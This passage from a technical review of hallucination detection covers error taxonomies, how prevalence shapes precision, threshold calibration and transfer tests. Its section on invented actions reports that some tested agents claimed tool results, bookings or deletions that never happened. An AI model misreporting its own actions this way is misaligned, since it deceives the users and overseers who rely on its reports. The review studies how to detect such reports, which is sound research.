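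Their dataset has 693 records of agents at work, with an average of 7.6 steps, and a list of 14 error types. The list has no type for a chain of errors. Instead, annotators trace each chain back to its origin and label that step:

t* = the earliest step t for which correcting t gives the right final answer

Developers can use this to decide where to start a repair, but it reduces several errors to one. It can also fail to identify any error when the errors are independent. Suppose an agent planning a trip misreads the Orrin ferry's capacity as 60 and separately misreads the month without a service as June. If either mistake alone would spoil the plan, correcting one isn't enough, so no step meets the definition unless the agent happens to avoid the second mistake when it repeats the later steps. The definition also excludes false statements that leave the final answer right.

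Language models have difficulty finding the step where an error began. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 13 models tested, picked the right step in 41% of the faulty records. For errors in using tools, five proprietary models averaged 12%, compared with 7% for guessing. These records are harder than average because Liu and colleagues had removed those on which four model judges fully agreed.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested how a single early error affects an agent's final answer. Seven models did the same tasks twice with simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service. In one run, a program changed one detail of the agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the final answer was wrong in 52% of the unchanged runs and 75% of the changed ones. With the change, agents failed more than half of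 the tasks they got right without it, most often because they never repeated the call with the correct detail.

A panel of three language models judged the same answers and found a rise of only 2.5 percentage points. The judges had a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but not the correct temperature, so they couldn't check the figure in the answer.

Errors can also build up over a conversation. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on all or a sample of its 950 difficult opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. In every subject except programming, the share of unsupported claims rose in later answers.

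Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes. For research papers, 4% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answers reappeared later. This only partly supports their explanation, since most wrong references did not reappear. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In programming, where follow-ups tended to narrow the task to one function or one bug, errors became rarer.

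AuthenHallu's list has a type for answers that contradict earlier ones, but that type doesn't cover repeated errors, where a later answer agrees with an earlier one and both are wrong. Neither HAD's list nor AgentHallu's has a separate type for repeated errors.

### Real citations and invented actions

A reference can be genuine and still not support the claim attached to it. In one example from *HalluHard*, a model claims that the SimpleQA question set covers time-sensitive knowledge and cites the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists and the citation details are correct, but SimpleQA's designers required answers that do not change over time.

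To catch such errors, Fan and colleagues told models to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge looked up the source, read the full text where possible, and checked separately whether the reference was real and whether it supported the claim. The table shows how often citations failed each check for questions about research papers.

| Model | Web search | Reference wrong | Claim not supported |
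|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the wrong references but far fewer of the unsupported claims. With search, at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims and at least 22% of Claude Opus 4.5's cited a real paper that did not support them. These minimums assume that every wrong reference also had an unsupported claim. The judge was strict, and counted a claim as unsupported if any part of it was missing from the source. Many papers were also available only as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

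Some taxonomies now include this pattern, at least in part. *HalluHard* treats it as a separate type of failure, and HAD's "fictional attribution" covers invented claims and quotations about real things. But a detector needs the cited document to recognise the pattern. Fan and colleagues compared their judge with SAFE, an earlier method that reads only search-result excerpts. On about 120 claims, their judge agreed with human annotators on whether the source supported the claim 88% of the time, compared with 82% for SAFE.

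Agents can make similar false reports about their own actions. An agent in Gurram's tests might write both a request to the weather tool and a final answer with a temperature in a single output. The program running the agent accepted the final answer and never sent the request, so the temperature was made up.

Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs reported a tool result when no tool had run. These rates reflect both the model and the program that runs it. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with Gurram's program and in 93.5% with the model's built-in format for tool calls. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

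People also have trouble seeing these errors. Three annotators labelled 100 of the runs and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Gurram also wrote a program that checked each run against the log of tool calls and the correct results. It could score 85 of the 100 runs, and it disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18 of those. Gurram then reran the simulated tools for these 18 runs. The results supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none, and two remained unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. Four others were correct refusals, such as declining to cancel an event that did not exist, which the annotators had marked as errors. The annotators, like the model judges, had only task descriptions to compare the answers with.

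Detection is much easier with the log. A simple rule flags runs that have no tool output but whose answer claims a result. The rule had 96% precision and 66% recall, measured against labels from a language model.

Taxonomies for agents only partly cover false reports. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool hallucination as choosing a wrong or non-existent tool, or giving it invalid arguments. That definition excludes an agent that claims to have sent an email without calling any tool. AgentHallu's nearest type, "Missing Tool", covers the agent's failure to call the tool but not the false claim that follows. Gurram's checker does cover the claim, in a category called "fabricated" that also includes reports that a booking or deletion succeeded when it did not.

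### Omissions and outdated facts

Suppose someone with the note about the Orrin ferry asks how a group of 30 can cross in January, and the assistant answers, "The Orrin ferry carries up to 40 passengers." The note supports every word, but the answer omits that the ferry does not run in January. A detector that checks each statement against the note will find no error. To catch the omission, it has to search the note for facts that are relevant to the question but missing from the answer.

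HAD's list has two types that can apply to omissions. "Information omission" covers tasks that require a complete account of the input, such as a paraphrase. "Factual inference error" includes leaving out key details in a way that misrepresents the facts. Tang and colleagues' merged summary labels don't count omissions as errors, so a detector trained on them would learn not to flag omissions. The answer about the ferry isn't a hallucination if the term means a false or unsupported statement, so a developer who wants to detect such answers has to add them to the list.

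The taxonomies also differ on whether outdated facts count as hallucinations. If the ferry now takes 60 passengers, a model that answers "40" from old training data is wrong. AuthenHallu's annotators and HAD would both count this as a factual error, but neither list has a separate category for outdated facts. Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination because the answer agrees with the training data. Fan and colleagues also leave out outdated information, which they treat as a bias in the training data. Under their procedure, a claim that correctly cites a withdrawn medical guideline would pass.

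Errors of this kind may be common in real chats. In AuthenHallu's topic on dates, 60% of responses were wrong. The topic's typical words include "today", "current" and "yesterday", which suggests that many users asked for information that a model without a clock or a web connection could not have. A detector with old reference documents has the same problem. Labels also go out of date, so annotators who read 2023 chats in 2025 need a rule for facts that changed in between.

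### Why a detector misses a real error

The simplest case is an error that the taxonomy has no type for. Invented tool results are one example under Qi and colleagues' definition. Another comes from *HalluHard*'s programming questions, where the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist, so code that runs but computes the wrong thing counts as sound. A detector may still catch errors that have no type, particularly if it compares claims with evidence, but nobody can measure how often because the test set contains no such errors.

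An error type can also be in the taxonomy but missing from the training data, as violations of common sense were for FactCC. Lin and colleagues adapted HalluPeer's broad categories from an earlier list but dropped its "Other" category, because a model can't insert an error that has no description. They acknowledge that natural errors may involve complex reasoning failures that are hard to imitate by editing single sentences.

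In other cases, a detector has a definition and plenty of examples of an error but still can't recognise it. For HAD, Xu and colleagues generated about 9,000 training examples for each type of factual error, more than for any other type. The 14-billion-parameter model still correctly labelled only 21 of 66 test examples with a single wrong fact, and 9 of 54 with wrongly connected facts. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of background knowledge. Methods that compare embeddings also have trouble recognising errors that closely resemble correct answers.

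Each failure needs a different remedy. If the taxonomy lacks an error type, a developer has to add it, and a model can help by proposing new types. If the type is listed but lacks examples, the developer can label natural errors of that type. If the detector lacks the relevant knowledge, more examples probably won't help, but evidence may, as it did for some of HAD's factual types.

To find out why a detector missed certain errors, a developer can ask annotators to assign each one a type from the taxonomy. Errors that fit no type reveal a gap in the taxonomy. For the rest, the developer can count the training examples of each type and test whether the detector finds clear cases of it.

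### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of real errors that fit some type on the list. A test set made by inserting listed errors has 100% coverage by construction, so developers need a sample of natural errors to measure it. They should draw outputs at random from the product's actual use. Reading only the outputs a detector flagged, as Lin and colleagues did in their larger check of real reviews, leaves out the errors it missed.

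Annotators then look for every error, with access to whatever would reveal it, such as source documents, cited papers and tool-call logs. They should describe each error in their own words before they see the list of error types, and be able to choose no type. Liu and colleagues similarly described the errors in 140 agent records before grouping the descriptions into types.

If 20 of 200 errors fit no type in the taxonomy, coverage is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. How much annotators must read to find 200 errors depends on how common errors are. They would have to read about 640 responses at AuthenHallu's rate, and about 11,600 reviews at the rate in HalluPeer's real peer reviews (20 in 1,161).

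The same sample shows how common each error type is. These frequencies are the weights used to average a detector's recall on each type into its overall recall. The next table compares two sets of weights for a hypothetical detector that does well on the rarer types.

| Type | Recall (invented) | Equal shares | AuthenHallu's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-conflicting | 40% | 33.3% | 62.5% |
| Input-conflicting | 80% | 33.3% | 33.9% |
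| Context-conflicting | 90% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| **Overall recall** | | **70%** | **55%** |

Both columns use the same detector, but its recall is 15 points lower on the mix of errors from real chats. Error types are often more evenly represented in synthetic test sets than in real use. For example, to build HAD's test set, Xu and colleagues first drew 20 examples for every combination of task and error type.

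The figure of 55% still assumes that every error has a type. If c is the coverage and r₀ is the recall on errors outside the list, then

overall recall = c × 0.55 + (1 − c) × r₀

If a taxonomy covers 90% of errors and a detector catches 55% of those but none of the rest, its overall recall is about 50%. If it catches the rest at the same rate, recall stays at 55%. To find out how much a gap in the taxonomy matters, the developer therefore has to measure coverage and also run the detector on the errors that fit no type.

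An update to a product's tools can quickly make one type of error several times as common. When Qi and colleagues replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name, four recent, strong models chose a wrong or unavailable tool in 20% to 31% of cases, up from 4% to 9% with the original tools.

### Estimating the share of unseen patterns

Even a careful sample misses patterns that did not happen to occur in it. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the rarest patterns in a sample to estimate how much is still missing:

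share of future errors with an unseen pattern ≈ N₁ / N

N₁ / N estimates the share of future errors that will follow patterns not yet seen, where N is the number of errors in the sample and N₁ is the number of patterns that occur exactly once. For example, if annotators group 200 errors by pattern and 14 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimate is 14 / 200, or 7%.

An error removed from the sample and treated as the next to arrive would have a new pattern only if no other error in the sample shared it. This is true of 14 of the 200 errors, so the next error has about a 7% chance of having a new pattern.

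The estimate is fairly imprecise with a sample of this size. A common approximation for its standard error is

√(N₁(1 − N₁/N) + 2N₂) / N

where N₂ is the number of patterns that occur exactly twice. If there are ten of these, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 1% to 13%.

The result also depends on how finely the annotators divide the errors. AuthenHallu's three types occur 157, 85 and 9 times, so N₁ is zero, and so is the estimated chance that the next error will be of a new type. That estimate is correct but uninformative, because the type "conflicts with facts" covers almost any false statement. With a list as fine as HalluPeer's, many types would occur only once in a sample of 200, and the estimate would be much higher. A sensible approach is to group errors that need the same kind of evidence and the same kind of check. Two wrong dates would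 then count as one type, and an invented tool result as another.

The estimate also holds only if annotators can find the errors and future errors come from the same mix as the sample. It leaves out any unseen pattern that annotators would overlook, as Gurram's annotators overlooked invented tool results. A new generator, a new group of users or a renamed tool can change the mix, and the count then has to start again with new outputs.

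## How error rates and thresholds change a detector's results

A detector's recall can fall when the mix of error types changes. If errors only become rarer, recall stays the same, but most of the detector's alarms may be false.

The detector in the earlier example flagged 15 of 20 hallucinated answers and 10 of 80 sound ones, for a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. Suppose a second product has the same kinds of answers but ten times as many sound ones, 800 instead of 80. At the same threshold, the detector flags 15 hallucinated answers and 100 sound ones, so its precision falls to 0.13 and its F1 to 0.22. Its AUROC is the same in both products, because multiplying the sound answers by ten multiplies both the correctly and the incorrectly ranked pairs by ten.

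### Precision from Bayes' rule

Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, which is the share of sound outputs that set off an alarm. Of all outputs, a share rπ are hallucinated and flagged, and a share f(1 − π) are sound and flagged. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged output is hallucinated is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

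precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

A detector's precision depends on its recall divided by its false positive rate (r / f) and on the odds of a hallucination in the product where it is used. If those odds fall to a tenth and recall stays the same, the false positive rate also has to fall to a tenth to keep the same precision.

The effect can be large. On real reviews, the peer-review detector that Lin and colleagues trained on synthetic errors had a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 22.1% (252 of 1,141 sound reviews). The table applies the formula to this detector and to Claude Opus 4.7.

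| Share of reviews with a hallucination | Precision, trained Qwen3-32B | Precision, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 53% | 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 94% |
| 1.7% (the real reviews) | 7% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 62% |

Both detectors look good on a balanced test. On the real reviews, the trained detector's false positive rate could be at most 20 / 1,141, or about 1.8%, for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Claude's false positive rate is estimated from only three false alarms, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.8%. If Claude's recall is 85%, its precision on the real reviews could be anywhere from 66% to 96%.

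The trained detector had 87% precision and 85% recall on the synthetic NeurIPS reviews. If half of the reviews contained an injected error, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 13%, which fits the published accuracy. At a prevalence of 1.7%, the same rates would have given a precision of about 10%. Prevalence therefore explains almost all of the drop from 87% to 7%, and a change in the detector's behaviour explains the last few points. Its false positive rate rose, possibly because Lin and colleagues had filtered the benchmark's reviews for quality.

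A precision of 7% can be good enough for some uses. An editor who reads only the 272 flagged reviews finds all 20 known errors with less than a quarter of the reading. Lin and colleagues suggest passing the flagged reviews to a person or a stronger model. The same precision would be too low for a system that rejects reviews automatically.

### Checking citations

Conferences already face this problem with invented references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. ICLR 2026 ran an automatic checker on submissions and reported a significant false positive rate.

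Kim and colleagues tested such checkers on references with 14 types of error, including a false title with real authors and a real paper with the wrong venue. Just over half of the references in the main comparison contained an error. Kim and colleagues calculate that GPT-5.1's precision would be 4.0% if only 2% of references contained one. The table shows the published rates for four models, which worked without looking anything up, and what the formula gives at 2%.

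| Model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 on the benchmark | Precision at 2% | F1 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 11% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 4% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 3% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 16% | 0.24 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest F1 of the four detectors on the benchmark but the highest at 2% prevalence. It misses more than half of the errors, but its low false positive rate matters more when errors are rare. Someone who wants the highest F1 in this use would therefore pick the wrong detector if they relied on benchmark F1. A change in prevalence can't change the detectors' order by precision, because it multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by the same number for every detector.

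Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised its recall to 0.97 but its false positive rate to 0.48, so its precision would still be 4% if 2% of references were hallucinated. The best system in the comparison first runs a rule-based program and passes only uncertain references to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its recall was 0.99 and its false positive rate was 0.037, but about two thirds of its alarms would still be false at the same 2% rate. Kim and colleagues treat its scores as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

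These rates are per reference, but a conference makes decisions about whole papers. If a checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound reference, a paper with 40 of them has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of at least one false alarm.

### Moving a threshold between domains

The calculations so far keep the threshold fixed and change only the prevalence. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) moved thresholds between sets of questions with very different error rates. Four small open models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) each answered 50 questions from each of three sources, giving 600 answers in total. They hallucinated in 93% of answers to TruthfulQA, 74% of answers to real Google searches, and 2.5% of answers to multiple-choice school science questions.

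Cherif scored all 600 answers with six methods. Overall AUROC was 0.688 for the generator's rating of its own answer, 0.638 for agreement between samples, 0.584 for an entailment model, 0.527 for semantic entropy, 0.510 for a judge model and 0.454 for checking against retrieved documents. An earlier version of the paper, based on 24 questions and other generators, ranked the entailment model first, with an AUROC of 0.88. The larger test does not support that ranking, and on the Google searches the entailment model scored 0.41, worse than guessing.

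In the threshold test, Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on one source and applied it to the others. Thresholds from the two sources with high error rates gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on those sources, but only 0.06 on the school questions.

This looks like a complete failure of detection, but F1 itself depends on prevalence. In the notation above,

F1 = 2rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π) + π)

F1 depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated, as well as on how well a detector separates them from the rest. A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.84 when 74% of answers are hallucinated, but 0.12 when 2.5% are. A program that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.96 when 93% are hallucinated, 0.85 at 74% and 0.05 at 2.5%. The high scores in Cherif's test were therefore no better than those from flagging every answer, and much of the fall to 0.06 comes from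 the lower share of hallucinated answers.

Part of the fall in F1 comes from the threshold. Choosing the threshold on the school questions themselves raised F1 from 0.06 to 0.19, which is still poor. If the carried-over threshold caught all five hallucinations in the school questions, an F1 of 0.06 means that it also flagged about 157 of the 195 sound answers. Five hallucinations are too few for a precise comparison, since catching one more changes recall by 20 percentage points.

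A detector can rank answers well and still have low precision when hallucinations are rare. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.93 on the school questions, so on average 7% of the sound answers, or about 14, ranked as more suspect than a hallucinated one. A reader checking the most suspect answers first would have to go through those 14 to reach a typical one of the five hallucinations. In a set with 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers, the same AUROC would put only about seven sound answers ahead of the average hallucinated one. The 0.93 also overstates how well the detector ranks answers, because all five hallucinations came from one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, and among that model's own 50 answers the AUROC was 0.78.

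*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that when nearly all cases in a test are hallucinations, precision is close to 1 whatever the false positive rate. If 93% of cases are hallucinations and recall is 0.8, raising the false positive rate from 10% to 80% lowers precision only from 0.99 to 0.93. Such a test therefore gives almost no information about how the detector will perform when errors are rare.

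The paper proposes carrying over recall and the false positive rate from the test instead of precision. This works only if the new hallucinated and sound outputs resemble those in the test, and they often don't. Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate rose from 15% to 21% between the two public parts of *HALLMARK*, even though Kim and colleagues built both parts in the same way. The formula is best used to calculate how much of a drop in precision is due to prevalence, with the rest attributed to a change in the outputs.

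### The same score can mean different things

The best threshold can also differ between two tasks because error-free outputs get different scores. Tang and colleagues chose thresholds for detectors that score how consistent a news summary is with its article and flag summaries that score below the threshold. For every such detector, the best threshold was higher on average for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum.

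Tang and colleagues attribute this to how closely the summaries follow their articles. XSum summaries are heavily rephrased, so a detector has trouble confirming even correct ones and gives them low scores. In CNN/DailyMail summaries, even a small departure from the article may indicate an error. A detector with the CNN/DailyMail threshold would flag many correct XSum summaries, and one with the XSum threshold would miss errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries.

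The same could happen within one product. Given the note about the Orrin ferry, "It carries up to 40 passengers" might get a consistency score of 0.95, while the equally correct "A group of 38 would fit on board" gets 0.70. If an update makes the generator paraphrase more, a detector with a threshold of 0.80 will start to flag correct answers.

### Recalibrating on a local sample

The usual remedy is to recalibrate the detector by choosing a new threshold on labelled outputs from the product itself. Detectors that need no labelled errors for training often need some for this step. Belikova and Rykov note that uncertainty scores typically require a calibrated threshold, and ask researchers to report how they set it.

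*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, uses a test design that would also suit hallucination detectors. The researchers label 10% of the new dataset (48 to 102 images), choose the threshold that performs best on those images, and compare it with the old threshold on the other 90%. They repeat this over 200 random splits. The classifier and its AUROC stay the same throughout.

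Two details of this design would cause trouble when errors are rare. The researchers kept the proportions of healthy and diseased images the same in every sample, which requires knowing the labels beforehand. Without them, peer reviews would have to be sampled at random, and a sample of 200 would contain only three or four hallucinations. The researchers also chose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. If a lower threshold raised recall by five points and the false positive rate by four, J would improve, but on the 1,161 real reviews the detector would find one more error and raise about 46 more false alarms.

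A developer can instead set the threshold by how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a hallucination is 20 times as bad as reading a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when the probability of a hallucination is above 1 / 21, or about 5%. This rule works only if the detector's scores are true probabilities for the product. A detector trained on a balanced set overstates the probability of a hallucination when hallucinations are rare. The developer can correct for this with Bayes' rule, without new labels, if the prevalence is known and nothing else has changed since training. For example, a score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 on a balanced set. At a prevalence of 2%, the odds become 9 × 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%.

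Another option is to set the threshold by how many false alarms staff can handle. This is practical when hallucinations are rare, because it mainly requires sound outputs, which are plentiful. A small sample still gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. If a threshold flags 2 of 200 sound outputs, the true rate could be from 0.1% to 3.6%.

Small samples may make separate thresholds for each dataset work less well than a shared one. On CNN/DailyMail summaries by the newest models, Tang and colleagues found that QuestEval's balanced accuracy was 63.7% with a separate threshold for each source dataset and 70.2% with a single threshold. SummaC-Conv, a detector based on entailment, did better with separate thresholds, at 70.3% compared with 61.0% for a single threshold. The two settings also average the results differently, so the thresholds may not explain all of the difference.

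### What a new threshold cannot repair

A labelled sample can show that a detector's scores run backwards, which a developer can fix by reversing them. Cherif reversed the scores for semantic entropy, the judge model and the retrieval method. Reversal doesn't always help, as the retrieval method's AUROC was 0.454 after it and would have been 0.546 without it.

No threshold helps with errors that the detector scores like correct answers, such as a wrong answer that the generator repeats in every sample. A semantic entropy threshold low enough to flag that answer would also flag every correct answer on which the samples agree. A better threshold also can't raise the low AUROC of Vaddi and Vaddi's probes on new subjects, since AUROC covers all thresholds. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that a new subject requires new labels and a retrained classifier.

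Recall and the false positive rate together can show whether more than a detector's threshold has changed. Lowering the threshold can only raise both rates or leave them the same. Lin and colleagues point out that a threshold shift therefore can't explain the result of the peer-review test, where training on synthetic errors raised recall and lowered the false positive rate.

### How a good threshold goes out of date

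A new generator can undo a detector's calibration even when it hallucinates less than the old one. If a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and 10% of outputs contain a hallucination, 64% of its alarms are correct. If an improved generator hallucinates in only 2% of outputs, the share of correct alarms falls to about 25%. Staff who have learned to trust the alarms will find that most of them are now false.

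New users who ask about different things can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested wrongly flag too many papers published after the models' training data ends. A threshold set on older references would therefore produce more false alarms as people cite newer work. The detector itself can also change if another company hosts the model, because an update can alter its output without the customer changing anything. Kim and colleagues date their results for this reason.

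A developer can't tell why a detector's alarm rate has changed from the rate alone. The detector in the example flags 12.5% of outputs when the prevalence is 10%. If it starts flagging 20%, the prevalence may have doubled, in which case 80% of the alarms are correct. Or the prevalence may be the same and the false positive rate may have risen to about 13%, in which case only 40% of the alarms are correct. The developer has to label some of the new outputs to find out which happened.

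## How to test whether a detector transfers

A detector may score lower on new data because the outputs contain different errors, the errors are harder to find, the annotators defined errors differently, or a cue that gave away the labels in the original data is missing. The four views explain the drop differently, so they predict different results when a developer changes one factor at a time.

### What to leave out

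In each of these tests, the developer keeps something out of the training data and then tests the detector on it.

| Left out | What to measure | View it could refute | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error type | Recall on that type, with the false positive rate unchanged | If recall collapses: detectors built from a list also catch errors outside it | How the detector handles errors that nobody has described |
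| One generator | AUROC, and recall at the old threshold | If both hold: every generator needs its own labelled errors | Transfer to a new task |
| One task or dataset | The same, separately for each task | If they fall: a good list transfers. If they hold: every task needs its own labels | Which difference between the datasets caused a drop |
| A later period | Recall and false positive rate, with the detector unchanged | If they worsen: a detector built once from a list keeps working | Whether the generator, the users or the facts changed |
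| Natural errors, after training on synthetic ones | AUROC on both kinds, with topic and length matched | If it falls: synthetic errors are good enough. If it holds: scores on synthetic errors come from artifacts | Performance on other topics |

The developer runs an untrained detector on the same outputs to test the view that detection needs no list of error types. If its score also drops, the list can't be the only problem.

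Leaving an error type out of training requires reliable type labels. In an audit of 120 examples for *HIVE* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct in 94% of cases but on the type of error in 83%, and the automatic type labels were right in 78%. If 10% of wrong dates carry another label, some wrong dates stay in the training data and the test overstates how well the detector transfers. Types that look alike should also be left out together, as Xie and colleagues could have done with nonsensical and irrelevant replies.

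If a detector does worse in the test on a later period, a developer who has kept old prompts can narrow down the cause. Running the old prompts through the new generator shows the effect of the generator alone. If the old generator is still available, running new prompts through it shows the effect of new users and new questions.

Testing the move from synthetic to natural errors takes the most preparation. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model separately on several datasets. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's synthetic errors, but only 0.67 on the natural errors in RAGTruth's questions and 0.66 on those in TRIVIA+, their own set of 3,224 answers based on documents. However, the datasets differ in more than the type of error. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with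 29% and 35% in the other two, and a smaller share of hallucinated answers lowers F1 by itself. TRIVIA+ also has much longer documents, and the model's F1 on that dataset fell from 0.73 for documents under 1,000 characters to 0.50 for those over 5,000.

A matched test removes these differences. The developer collects natural errors from one product, then takes correct answers from the same product, on the same topics and of similar length. The developer inserts an error of the same type into each of these answers, and gives both test sets the same share of correct answers. If the detector still does much worse on the natural errors, topic, length, error type and the share of correct answers can't be the reason.

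### Crossing the changes

The developer also needs two comparison detectors to explain a drop, one trained on outputs like those in the test and one that needs no training. The table gives invented AUROCs for a detector trained on synthetic errors in generator A's answers to questions. Each middle row changes one thing.

| Test outputs | Detector under test | Detector trained on this row's kind of output | Untrained entailment model |
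|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Natural errors | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Generator B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| All three changes | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The detector's score drops by 0.12 on natural errors. A detector trained on natural errors and an untrained one both score 0.08 lower than in the first row, so about two thirds of the drop comes from natural errors being harder to detect. The other 0.04 comes from training on synthetic errors. On summaries, the score drops by 0.18, but a detector trained on summaries scores almost as well as in the first row. This drop comes from the training data, and training on labelled summaries would fix it. Changing the generator hardly affects the score.

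The three separate drops add up to 0.31, which would put the last row at about 0.61. The actual score is 0.52, so the changes seem to lower the score more together than they do separately. The developer would need rows with two changes each to see which combination is responsible. In the last row, the untrained model is clearly the better choice, although it was the worse one at the start.

Small test sets can't support such a reading. With 100 hallucinated and 100 sound outputs in each row, an AUROC near 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.06, and the difference between two such rows has a margin of almost ±0.09, so the 0.04 difference above could be due to chance.

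Few published tests use a crossed design. Goldshtein and colleagues came close by testing GURI on a new generator, a new kind of task, and both together. Deng and colleagues tested CHORD on new model families and, separately, on new benchmarks, where it averaged 0.78. They warn that these two results are not evidence that CHORD can handle both changes at once.

A crossed test could also settle a disagreement about why probes fail on new datasets. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that the direction in a model's activations that best separates hallucinated from sound answers differs between datasets. They think this reflects different types of hallucination more than dataset artifacts. But each of their three datasets has its own mix of errors, so error type and dataset change together. Testing the same two error types in each of two datasets would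 separate their effects.

### Four controls

The first control is a text-only baseline, a classifier that sees the answer but not the source, the question or the generator's activations. If it scores 0.85 and the full detector scores 0.87, there is little evidence that the detector checks anything against the source. Lee and colleagues used a narrower baseline that sees only the answer's length. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.61 on their three datasets, and their probes scored more than 0.34 higher. This rules out length as the explanation for the probes' performance, but wording could still explain it. The baseline should also go through the transfer test, because a detector that relies on an artifact shared by two benchmarks will appear to transfer between them.

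A baseline that uses only the task assigns every output the average hallucination rate for its task. On RAGTruth, a baseline of this kind did nearly as well as the leading detector, so a detector's high overall score may mostly reflect differences between tasks. Reporting results for each task separately exposes this problem.

The third control is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, which should bring AUROC down to about 0.5. If it doesn't, some step has used the test labels. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of a model's 32 layers and reports the one that does best on a test set of 100 hallucinated and 100 sound outputs. With shuffled labels, the best probe will still average about 0.58 if the probes' scores vary independently. Shuffling can't reveal an artifact, because it also breaks the link between the artifact and the label. For mixed datasets,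 shuffling only within each task is more informative, because a detector that only recognises the task will still score above 0.5 if error rates differ between tasks.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the shuffle 30 times for scores above 0.85. With 30 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/31, or about 3%, which is weak evidence in an audit with more than a hundred combinations of method and dataset. To call a result validated, they also required the lower end of a 95% interval to exceed 0.80 and the score to be clearly above that of their text-similarity control.

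The last control is to fix the threshold, and every other setting, before opening the test data. *DRIFT* (2026; its detector is unrelated to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe of the same name) picks the best layer for each dataset in its main experiments but uses layer 19 throughout its transfer test, because tuning on the target dataset would mean the test no longer measured transfer. Such settings can have a large effect. When Dubanowska and colleagues ran ReDeEP on Dolly, a small set of answers based on documents, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

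### The guidelines of Dubanowska and colleagues

Dubanowska and colleagues ask researchers to start from a rigorous definition of hallucination, and then give five guidelines for detectors that read a model's internals:

1. Compare the detector with naive rules based on features of the training set.
2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if it needs no labels.
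4. Check that it respects logic, such as negation.
5. Try to mark the part of the answer that is wrong.

Lee and colleagues follow the first two. They included the length baseline and also compared a plain logistic regression with 12 more complicated designs. The regression matched or beat all of them, with an average AUROC of 0.95. Their setup gives the model ready-made true and false answers, so the result may not hold for answers the model writes itself. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also include both kinds of comparison.

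Many papers now follow the third guideline, and some report much better results than Dubanowska and colleagues did. *TriLens* (2026) trains a probe on each of four benchmarks and tests it on the other three. Its average AUROC falls only from 0.91 on the training benchmark to 0.85 on the others, and none of the 12 transfers scores below 0.79. In the same test, SAPLMA's average falls from 0.78 to 0.68. In *DRIFT*, most transfers between four datasets reach an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 when the detector reads both question and answer. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) trains on three datasets and tests on the fourth, and its method raises SAPLMA's F1 by 2.6 to 4.3 points.

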